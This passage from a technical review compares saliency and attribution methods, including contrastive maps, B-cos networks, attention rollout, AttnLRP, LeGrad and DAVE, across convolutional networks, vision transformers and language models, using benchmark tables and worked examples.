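Subtraction shows how to increase A's lead over B, even if A itself falls, while projection shows how to raise A without changing B. Keeping B the same requires changing both pixels together, since raising pixel 1 alone would also raise B. A single bright pixel in a projected map is therefore hard to interpret. The difference between the logits is the more direct target for the question "why A and not B?"

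Projection also ignores how strongly each class responds. If A's gradient were exactly twice B's, projection would leave nothing, even though the same evidence would count twice as much for A. Subtraction would leave half of A's gradient. Williamson and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing the gradient's length before and after projection. All 4,774 maps kept at least a millionth of that length, but this threshold is so low that a map that kept only 1% would also have passed.

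*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses projection differently, keeping only the part of a text classifier's internal representation that separates two labels. In the two-pixel network, the direction that separates A from B is $(0, 2)$, and projecting the hidden values $(2, 1)$ onto it gives $(0, 1)$. The weighted sums for A and B still differ by 2. This kind of projection answers the same question as subtraction.

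CASE was the only method to pass the overlap test on every network, but part of this success follows from its formula. If two classes are each other's only rival, the cosine similarity between their projected gradients is exactly the negative of the similarity between their original gradients. Very similar gradients therefore become nearly opposite, as in the two-pixel network, where the similarity goes from 0.87 to −0.87. Averaging three rivals weakens this effect, and the photo's second most likely class may not be among the three. Still, a small overlap does little to show whether CASE has found the right evidence.

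Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the top 5% of pixels and measured the average drop in the network's confidence:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| AblationCAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
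| ScoreCAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |

On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than AblationCAM and LayerCAM. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM did significantly better than CASE. Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but in their own figures it did clearly worse.

Contrast therefore did little harm by this measure, except on VGG. The method also needs a gradient for every rival class and a reliable count of the network's mistakes. That count is hard to get with little data or very uneven classes. Results were similar with one, three, five or ten rival classes.

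### Training the network for one step

Rebuffi and colleagues change the network instead of the formula. Before drawing a map for a class, they train the network for a single step on the photo, with that class as the label. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the training loss, the new weights are

$$\theta' = \theta - 2\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, x).$$

They then draw the map with $\theta'$, using any method they like. The formula comes from asking which parts of the photo matter to the loss after a training step. For a small $\epsilon$, that loss is about $\ell(\theta, x) - \epsilon\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, x)\rVert^2$. Its gradient contains second derivatives, but a finite-difference approximation reduces it to an ordinary gradient at $\theta'$. This adds only one forward and backward pass.

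For nearly all methods, the step with $\epsilon = 0.001$ weakened the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes. In the photo of a corgi, the map for "black widow spider" became more random. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected this, because a step towards a class absent from the photo should destroy any structure in its map.

It is less clear whether this makes the maps more specific. Gradient times input had a negative correlation before the step. Such a correlation can be accurate, so moving it towards zero may remove real information. The two maps also come from slightly different networks, so they no longer explain why a single network scored one class higher than another.

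The extra training step also affects how much the map depends on the network's weights. When Rebuffi and colleagues randomised VGG16 from the top down, the map for an Irish terrier persisted through more randomised layers with the step than without it. They take this as a sign of stronger class sensitivity. But a training step gives even a partly random network some information about the label, so some of the map's structure may come from that step rather than from what the network had already learned.

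*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) also uses training gradients. It combines the gradient's role in reducing a loss with Grad-CAM's way of weighting activation maps, and needs no changes to the photo.

### Why this word and not another?

A language model chooses its next word from tens of thousands of candidates, so a map for one word combines the reasons for choosing it over many different alternatives. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary map usually gives the highest score to "from". That word matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit just as well.

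Yin and Neubig therefore choose a foil, a word that the model could have predicted instead. With "crying" as the foil, the map marks "dog", and with "walking" it marks "stop". If $q(y_t \mid x)$ is the model's score for the predicted word and $q(y_f \mid x)$ its score for the foil, contrastive gradient times input gives input word $i$ the score

$$S^*(x_i) = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big),$$

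where $x_i$ is the vector that represents the word. They adapted two other methods in the same way. One takes the norm of the gradient of the difference, and the other erases each word in turn and measures how the difference changes.

Grammar can partly show which word a map should highlight. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" determines that "themselves" is right and "herself" is wrong. Yin and Neubig used 12 sets of such sentence pairs and checked how highly each map ranked the deciding word. With GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive maps generally did better, while the ordinary ones did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. A weakness of the test is that it assumes the model follows the grammatical rule, just as checking maps against object outlines in photos assumes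 the model uses the object.

They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Each condition had 800 answers:

| Explanation | Correct, ordinary | Correct, contrastive | Useful, ordinary | Useful, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – | – | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 64.6% | 46.5% | 64.9% |

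Yin and Neubig report that contrast improved accuracy significantly once they accounted for differences between participants and word pairs. The gain was only 13 more correct answers out of 800 for gradient times input and 12 for erasure. Students found the contrastive version of erasure useful far more often, but their accuracy hardly improved, so people finding an explanation useful is weak evidence that it helps them.

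Contrast can also show which decisions rely on similar evidence. Yin and Neubig grouped thousands of foils by the similarity of their maps. When the target was "he", one group consisted of female pronouns, and the model often relied on names such as "Veronica" to choose the pronoun's gender.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) developed the idea further by tracing how much each input word adds to a logit inside the model. The contribution of word $s$ to the choice of $w$ over the foil $f$ is

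$$\Delta\text{logit}_{(w-f)\leftarrow s} = \Delta\text{logit}_{w\leftarrow s} - \Delta\text{logit}_{f\leftarrow s}.$$

The study applied the method to several sizes of GPT-2 and to the language models OPT and BLOOM.

### A better answer or another question?

Elisha and colleagues treat contrastive maps as answers to separate questions. Their taxonomy has two dimensions. One is whether the question compares the class with an alternative, and the other is whether it concerns a single class or a group of classes. Each question has its own target:

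| Question | Target |
|---|---|
| Why sports car? | Score of "sports car" |
| Why sports car and not convertible? | Score of "sports car" minus score of "convertible" |
| Why sports car and not another car? | Score of "sports car" minus the sum for the other cars |
| Why a car? | Sum of the scores of all cars |
| Why a car and not a truck? | Sum for cars minus sum for trucks |

The third target can mislead. Suppose wheels add 1 to the score of "sports car" and 1 to the score of each of nine other kinds of car. Wheels then contribute $1 - 9 = -8$ to the target, as if they were strong evidence against a sports car. Subtracting the average of the nine scores instead of their sum would give 0, which makes more sense for a feature that all cars share.

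Elisha and colleagues also designed a removal test for each comparison. For two classes, they black out between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and record the gap between the two classes' probabilities at each step. This suits contrastive maps much better than tracking confidence in one class. But they used a version of every method suited to each comparison, so their results do not show how much a contrastive map gains over an ordinary one. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, iterated integrated attributions, a method that integrates gradients over several layers, scored 25.1 on this test, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients.

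Under the taxonomy, whether contrast improves a map depends on the question being asked. A map of the ears explains why the network chose "terrier" over "poodle" better than a map of the whole dog does, but it may hide whether the network used the dog at all. Similarly, if the network relies heavily on the lawn for both breeds, the lawn cancels out and the contrastive map shows only the ears. An engineer looking for this kind of fault needs the ordinary map, or a comparison with a class for which the network does not rely on lawns.

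*DiffCAM* (2025) compares a photo with a reference group of other photos, which may even belong to the same class. It could, for instance, show how one terrier differs from a chosen set of other terriers, a difference that no class score measures.

### Networks built to explain themselves

All these methods explain a network after training. B-cos networks instead change the network so that its own computation yields a map. They replace ordinary weighted sums with a transformation that depends on how well the input $x$ matches the weights $w$. If $w$ has length 1, the output is

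$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; w^\top x.$$

With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B = 2$, an input at an angle of 60 degrees to the weights produces half the output it would with $B = 1$, because its cosine is 0.5. To get strong outputs, training has to align the weights with patterns in the photos, which makes the weights easier to recognise when displayed.

For a given photo, the cosine is a fixed number, so each layer acts as a matrix. Multiplying these matrices gives a single matrix $W(x)$ for the whole network, and $W_{c,i}(x)\,x_i$ is the contribution of pixel $i$ to class $c$. If the network has no biases, the contributions to a class add up exactly to its logit. Subtracting one class's contributions from another's then gives a contrastive map that adds up to the difference between their logits.

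*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that averages maps over slightly rotated and noisy copies of a photo. The paper tests two B-cos vision transformers, one of which begins with convolutional layers. It measures how often a map's highest point falls in the correct photo of a grid, and how much of the map falls inside the object's bounding box in ordinary photos.

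| Method | Grid, B-cos | Grid, B-cos with convolution | Box, B-cos | Box, B-cos with convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 55.7% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 58.0% | 57.7% | 65.3% | 67.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 60.3% | 61.3% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| The network's own map | 79.7% | 87.7% | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| DAVE | 84.0% | 88.4% | 78.6% | 79.6% |

The networks' own maps were far better than the three gradient methods at finding the right photo in a grid. They had a smaller advantage in the box test, where the network without convolution beat SmoothGrad by only 1.2 percentage points. Part of the benefit comes from the networks themselves. On four ordinary vision transformers, gradient times input found the right photo 30% to 33% of the time, compared with about 55% on these networks. These tests use different objects in different places, so they do not show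 whether B-cos maps can separate two breeds of dog.

A map can describe the computation exactly and still give a score of zero to a pixel that affects the output. For example, a single B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and input $(2, 1)$ has a cosine of 0.89 and an output of 1.79, all of which the map assigns to pixel 1. But if pixel 2 rises from 1 to 2, the cosine falls and the output drops to 1.41. Pixel 2 gets a score of zero because it affects the output only through the cosine, which the map treats as fixed.

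Using a B-cos network also means replacing the original one. B-cosification requires less training because it fine-tunes an existing network instead of starting from scratch. As with CAM, however, the resulting map explains the modified network and may not explain the original.

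## Do the findings hold for vision transformers?

The findings partly hold for vision transformers. As with convolutional networks, pixel-level gradient maps localise badly, and a method that ignores the class cannot distinguish a dog from a cat. But Grad-CAM fails on some transformers, and in a standard transformer, unlike in a convolutional network, early layers don't offer finer detail than late ones.

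### From patches to a class score

A vision transformer cuts the photo into squares, usually of 16 by 16 pixels, so a photo of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector called a token and adds a positional encoding, which records where the patch was. The network also adds a class token, which starts out the same for every photo. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, write block $l$ of the network as

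$$\hat Z^l = \mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^l = \mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat Z^l) + \hat Z^l,$$

where $Z^l$ contains all the tokens. MSA is self-attention, which mixes the tokens, and MLP is a small dense network that processes each token separately. The added terms are residual connections, which carry every token forward and let each step only adjust it.

In self-attention, each token $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Token $i$ pays attention $A_{ij}$ to token $j$ and receives the weighted sum $o_i$:

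$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each block does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads". After the last block, a linear classifier takes only the class token as input.

All of this causes problems for older methods. Cutting the photo into patches leaves a grid pattern in pixel-level gradient maps. Attention lets a token take in information from anywhere in the photo from the first block on, so a late token may contain little about its own patch. To use Grad-CAM, software drops the class token and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes. This assumes that each token still represents its original place in the photo. Eriksson and colleagues found that good maps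 of this kind are rare.

When a vision transformer classifies from its class token alone, the classifier does not use the final patch tokens, so their gradient is zero and a Grad-CAM map computed from them is blank. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, therefore computed their maps from the tokens that enter the last block.

Residual connections are a problem for LRP. Suppose a token has the value 100 and the block adds −99, which leaves 1. If the result has a relevance of 1, the basic rule assigns 100 to the old value and −99 to the update. These scores still sum to 1, but their magnitudes can grow from block to block.

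### Attention rollout ignores the class

Since attention weights already measure how much one token takes from another, the simplest transformer maps use them directly. Attention rollout combines the weights of all blocks. If $A_l$ is the attention matrix of block $l$, averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

$$R_l = \tfrac12\,(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I.$$

The identity stands for the residual connection. The map is the class token's row of the final matrix, without the token's own entry.

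In a simple example, a photo has one dog patch and one cat patch, and the network has two blocks. In both blocks, the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.6 to the dog and 0.2 to the cat, while each patch attends only to itself. After one block, the class token's row, with entries for itself, the dog and the cat, is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. After two, it is $(0.36, 0.48, 0.16)$.

These scores are the same for "dog" and "cat" because no class score appears in the formula. Rollout therefore has no target specificity, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out. The classifier's weights don't appear either, so randomising them would leave the map unchanged, as it did for EigenCAM. Rollout also ignores the values $v_j$. A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute almost nothing if its value vector is close to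 zero.

Rollout also has a problem with depth, because it multiplies non-negative matrices, and long products of such matrices tend towards rank one. Adding the identity matrix slows this down, but with enough blocks the class token's map will resemble the map for any other token.

Rollout maps are not class-specific, which is a problem in photos with several objects. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) measured the overlap (IoU) between maps and labelled objects. Rollout scored 0.36 on ImageNet but only 0.07 on PASCAL VOC, where photos often contain several objects. AG-CAM, which weights attention by class gradients, fell less, from 0.52 to 0.36.

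Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, compared two ways of improving rollout. One multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class before the blocks are combined. The other keeps the heads separate and discards all values that are not well above the head's average. These are the results for photos of Mexican buildings in four architectural classes:

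| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Correlation with where people looked |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.41 |
| With filtering | 0.323 | 0.45 |
| With class gradients | 0.296 | 0.46 |
| With both | 0.282 | 0.49 |

Class gradients lowered the deletion score more than filtering did. The differences were small compared with the spread between photos, which was about 0.15 to 0.18 for both measures.

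### Bringing the class back in

Chefer and colleagues keep the structure of rollout but replace the attention matrix. They start LRP from the chosen class and propagate relevance through the whole network, which gives every attention weight a relevance $R^{(b)}$ in block $b$. They multiply it by the gradient of the class score, drop negative products, average over the heads and add the identity:

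$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}.$$

The calculation now depends on the class at every block. If attention to the dog lowers the cat score, the product for "cat" is negative at the dog's entry, so that entry is removed.

Chefer and colleagues stop relevance from growing at residual connections by dividing it in proportion to the absolute value of each branch's total. In the example with 100 and −99, the branches receive 100/199 and 99/199, or about 0.50 each. This keeps the sum at 1 but hides that the two branches had opposite signs.

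AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives attention its own LRP rules instead. In the product of attention weights and values, each factor gets half the relevance. For the softmax, it uses a first-order Taylor approximation. If $Z_{ij}$ is the attention score before the softmax, the formula that Nishankar and colleagues give simplifies to

$$R_{Z_{ij}} = Z_{ij}\Big(R_{A_{ij}} - A_{ij}\sum_k R_{A_{ik}}\Big).$$

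Suppose a token splits its attention evenly between two others, and the first receives all the relevance, which totals 1. The brackets are then 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so if the scores are positive, attention to the second token counts against the class. AttnLRP keeps these negative values, whereas the $z^+$-rule, which made LRP insensitive to the target class in convolutional networks, discards them.

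AttnLRP leaves out the relevance that reaches the positional encodings. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds it back, which improved one perturbation score by an average of 3.97 points across three sizes of vision transformer. Maps made from the positional part alone performed about as well as ordinary AttnLRP. This suggests that these networks rely on a patch's position as well as its content.

LeGrad uses no relevance and treats each block separately. It averages the tokens that leave block $l$, applies the final classifier to this average and takes the score $s^l$ for the chosen class. The map is the positive part of the gradient with respect to that block's attention, averaged over the $h$ heads and the $n+1$ attending tokens:

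$$\hat E^l = \frac{1}{h\,(n+1)}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{i,\cdot}}\Big)^+.$$

The final map averages the maps from all blocks. Each block's map shows what would raise the class score if the classifier read that block directly. The final map therefore reflects a series of provisional scores, most of which the network never computes.

On 4,276 ImageNet photos with object outlines, LeGrad reached a mean IoU of 58.7% with a CLIP model, which learns from images and their captions. Grad-CAM reached 44.5% and rollout 40.6%. On OpenImages, where Bousselham and colleagues drew a map for each class in the photo, LeGrad scored 48.4% and the next best method 9.4%. Both tests keep only the area above the midpoint of the map's range, which lowers the score of any map with one sharp peak.

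DAVE, the method by Wróbel and colleagues, goes all the way to the pixels. It treats each layer as a matrix $L(X)$ that depends on the input and multiplies it. The derivative of such a layer has two parts:

$$D_XF = L(X) + \big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X.$$

The first part describes what the layer did to this input. DAVE discards the second part, which describes how the matrix itself would change if the input changed. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a weight equal to that input, so that $F(x) = x\cdot x$. At $x = 3$, the weight times the input equals the output, 9. The full gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18.

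DAVE computes this for 50 copies of the photo with small rotations, shifts, flips and noise, moves the results back into position, averages them and multiplies the average by the pixels. This removes most of the grid pattern, because the pattern stays in place while the photo moves. The drawback, as with the maps of B-cos networks, is that a patch that matters only because it changes where the network attends can get a score near zero.

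### Finding an object and finding the right one

Wróbel and colleagues ran their grid and box tests on ordinary vision transformers too. Their summary describes the grid test as checking a map's highest point, but the formula they give is the localisation score, for which an even map gets 25%. The table includes a standard ViT-B, DeiT-III (a similar network with improved training) and DINO, which learned without labels and then received a linear classifier:

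| Method | Grid, ViT-B | Grid, DeiT-III | Grid, DINO | Box, ViT-B | Box, DeiT-III | Box, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 55.3% | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9% | 31.7% | 37.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 72.2% |
| LeGrad | 47.7% | 34.6% | 29.0% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 60.8% | 77.7% | 76.0% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 55.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 80.8% | 81.9% | 81.6% |
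| DAVE | 60.2% | 65.8% | 51.3% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 83.4% |

Gradient times input is close to chance on the grids, as it was at the pixels of convolutional networks. On DINO, LeGrad puts 82.3% of its attribution inside the object's box but only 29.0% in the correct photo of a grid, so it locates objects but hardly distinguishes the chosen one from the others. This may be because DINO's classifier was trained on only the final class token, while LeGrad applies the classifier to averages of all tokens in every block.

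DAVE does best on all the grids but still places between a third and a half of its positive attribution in the wrong photos. Some of this attribution may be accurate, since attention lets every photo in the grid influence the class token.

Deletion tests rank the methods differently. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) removed pixels from least to most important and recorded how well DeiT-III's confidence held up. LeGrad scored 63.4, DAVE 62.1 and AttnLRP 46.1, where higher is better. When they kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings, average confidence was 58.9% for DAVE, 50.6% for AttnLRP and 27.3% for LeGrad. LeGrad's broad maps seem good at identifying pixels the network can do without, but poor at picking out the few it needs most.

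### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether rankings from convolutional networks carry over. They applied 13 methods to 1,000 photos from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-level outlines, and always explained the predicted class. ResNet-50 represented convolutional networks. The seven transformers were the following:

- ViT-B/16, in which every token can attend to every other;
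- Swin-B, which restricts attention to small windows;
- PVT-v2, in which tokens attend to a shrunken version of the grid;
- MaxViT-S, which combines windows with a sparse grid across the image;
- MobileViT-v2, which mixes convolution and attention;
- two sizes of EfficientViT, which replaces the softmax with a cheaper linear formula.

They used the pointing game with the object's bounding box, where a random point scores 0.61, and its energy version with the object's exact outline, where a random map scores 0.18. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the photo:

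| Network | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

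Grad-CAM scores perfectly on three networks when measured by the box, but only 0.51 to 0.60 when measured by the outline, so nearly half of its attribution lies outside the object. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that its dominance was largely an artefact of the boxes. The boxes explain the perfect scores better than they explain Grad-CAM's lead over other methods. VarGrad ties with or beats Grad-CAM on four networks by the box and on five by the outline, while Grad-CAM remains clearly ahead on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S by either measure. The outline test also penalises coarse maps, such as those from Swin-B's last layer, whose 32-pixel-wide cells spill over the edge of any object.

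Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT by both measures. The network still ends in a 7 by 7 grid, but linear attention spreads information across all of it. In a sample of 20 photos, the strength of the final features varied about half as much between positions as in Swin-B. When features are this even, weighting their channels does little to distinguish one position from another.

Grad-CAM++ has a different weakness. Its weights divide a second derivative by a sum of second and third derivatives, and that sum can come close to zero when the class token attends to every patch. On ViT-B/16, the highest point of its map fell inside the box 49% of the time, less often than a random point. On average, tiny changes to the photo altered its maps about 90 times as much as on ResNet-50, though a few extreme photos account for most of this difference.

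The rank correlation between different networks' box-test rankings of the methods averaged 0.35 across all eight networks, and it was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. By this measure, a method's rank on one network only weakly predicts its rank on another. But eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, so small differences in score determine much of that ranking.

The pattern is clearer in the outline scores, which are available for six methods. The ranking of these methods correlates with their ResNet-50 ranking at 0.82 to 0.97 for the first five transformers, but at about −0.1 for both sizes of EfficientViT. Six methods are a small sample, but the result suggests that linear attention, which EfficientViT uses, changes the ranking much more than transformers in general do.

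Two networks can also need different maps because they use different evidence. Trędowicz and colleagues searched for small sets of pixels, called masks, that preserve a network's output. For the same photos, the masks for a vision transformer and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33. Masks from repeated searches on one network correlated at 0.83 to 0.87, so randomness in the search cannot explain the difference.

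### Which blocks should a map use?

A standard vision transformer has the same 14 by 14 grid in every block, so its early blocks lack the resolution advantage of early convolutional layers. Late blocks have a different problem, because their tokens have mixed with one another. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) gives this mixing as a likely reason why last-block attention in DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, often marks the background. Rollout that left out the noisy early blocks but kept the last one did better than both last-block attention and full rollout.

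Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, offer a general recipe. They split the network at block $l$, explain only the part $f_l$ above it in terms of its input $x_l$, repeat this for every block from the middle one, $m$, to the last, and add up the maps:

$$M = \sum_{l=m}^{L-1} A(f_l)(x_l).$$

Here $A$ can be any attribution method. When Mehri and colleagues dropped the starting blocks one at a time, keeping all the blocks and starting in the middle stood out. Starting in the middle gave the best overall results with DecompX, a method that traces how each token contributes to the output. DecompX maps that started from the first blocks were noisy.

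Adding maps also avoids the shrinking of scores towards zero that multiplying them can cause. If each of 12 blocks passes on a tenth of a patch's score, the product is $10^{-12}$. One rollout-based method gave almost entirely blank maps on ViT-B for this reason and did worse than random.

Su and Luo measured how the number of blocks affects BiCAM, their own method. In each block, BiCAM multiplies the class token's attention to a patch by that patch's value and by the class gradient, and it keeps the sign. In a photo of an elephant and a zebra, the elephant is positive and the zebra negative for "tusker", and the signs swap for "zebra". On PASCAL VOC, with a 12-block ViT-B/16, the positive parts scored as follows:

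| Blocks used | IoU with the chosen object | Share of the object covered | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.284 | 39% | 0.475 |
| Last 8 | 0.370 | 59% | 0.463 |
| Last 4 | 0.209 | 26% | 0.457 |
| Last 1 | 0.149 | 18% | 0.350 |

Leaving out the first four blocks improved localisation, but the deletion score was slightly better with all blocks included. Su and Luo interpret the drop in IoU from eight blocks to four as a sign that the middle blocks contain useful information. But the four-block map was more precise, with 68% of its marked area on the object compared with 61%. Its IoU was lower because less of the object exceeded the threshold. Changing a temperature setting that smooths the attention also lowered IoU, from 0.370 to 0.206, with the same blocks. These figures are therefore weak evidence about which blocks contain information about the class.

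The best block can also vary from photo to photo, as Eriksson and colleagues found for Grad-CAM. Someone who tries several blocks and keeps the most convincing map will usually find one that marks the object, whether or not the network relied on the object.

### When the protocol decides the winner

In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, the ranking of methods also depended on what replaced the deleted patches. Their network sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and it classified 57% of 116 test scans correctly. Grad-CAM and gradient rollout, which adds class gradients to attention rollout, did best. Gradient rollout led by 0.001 with black patches, Grad-CAM led by 0.010 with white patches, and they tied with hidden patches. Both gaps are well within the confidence intervals, so the study gives no reason to prefer either method.

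Averaging the maps over the three diagnoses, with absolute gradients, made a larger difference. Poolpol and colleagues did this for every class-specific method, not only Grad-CAM, so that they could compare them fairly with plain attention. These are the deletion scores with hidden patches, where lower is better and random order scores 0.512:

| Method | For the chosen class | Averaged over classes |
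|---|---|---|
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-block attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

Without access to the class, gradient rollout is no better than ordinary rollout, and Grad-CAM is worse. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of class-specific methods' advantage comes from access to the class, whatever the mechanism. But they removed that access and switched to absolute gradients at the same time, so the switch may account for some of the loss.

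Grad-SAM and HiResCAM lost almost nothing. Either their maps for the three diagnoses were already similar, or the differences between the maps did not affect the test result. Grad-SAM and gradient rollout both weight attention by class gradients. They differ mainly in that Grad-SAM adds up the blocks and gradient rollout multiplies them. Multiplying did clearly better here, although Mehri and colleagues had found adding safer on other networks.
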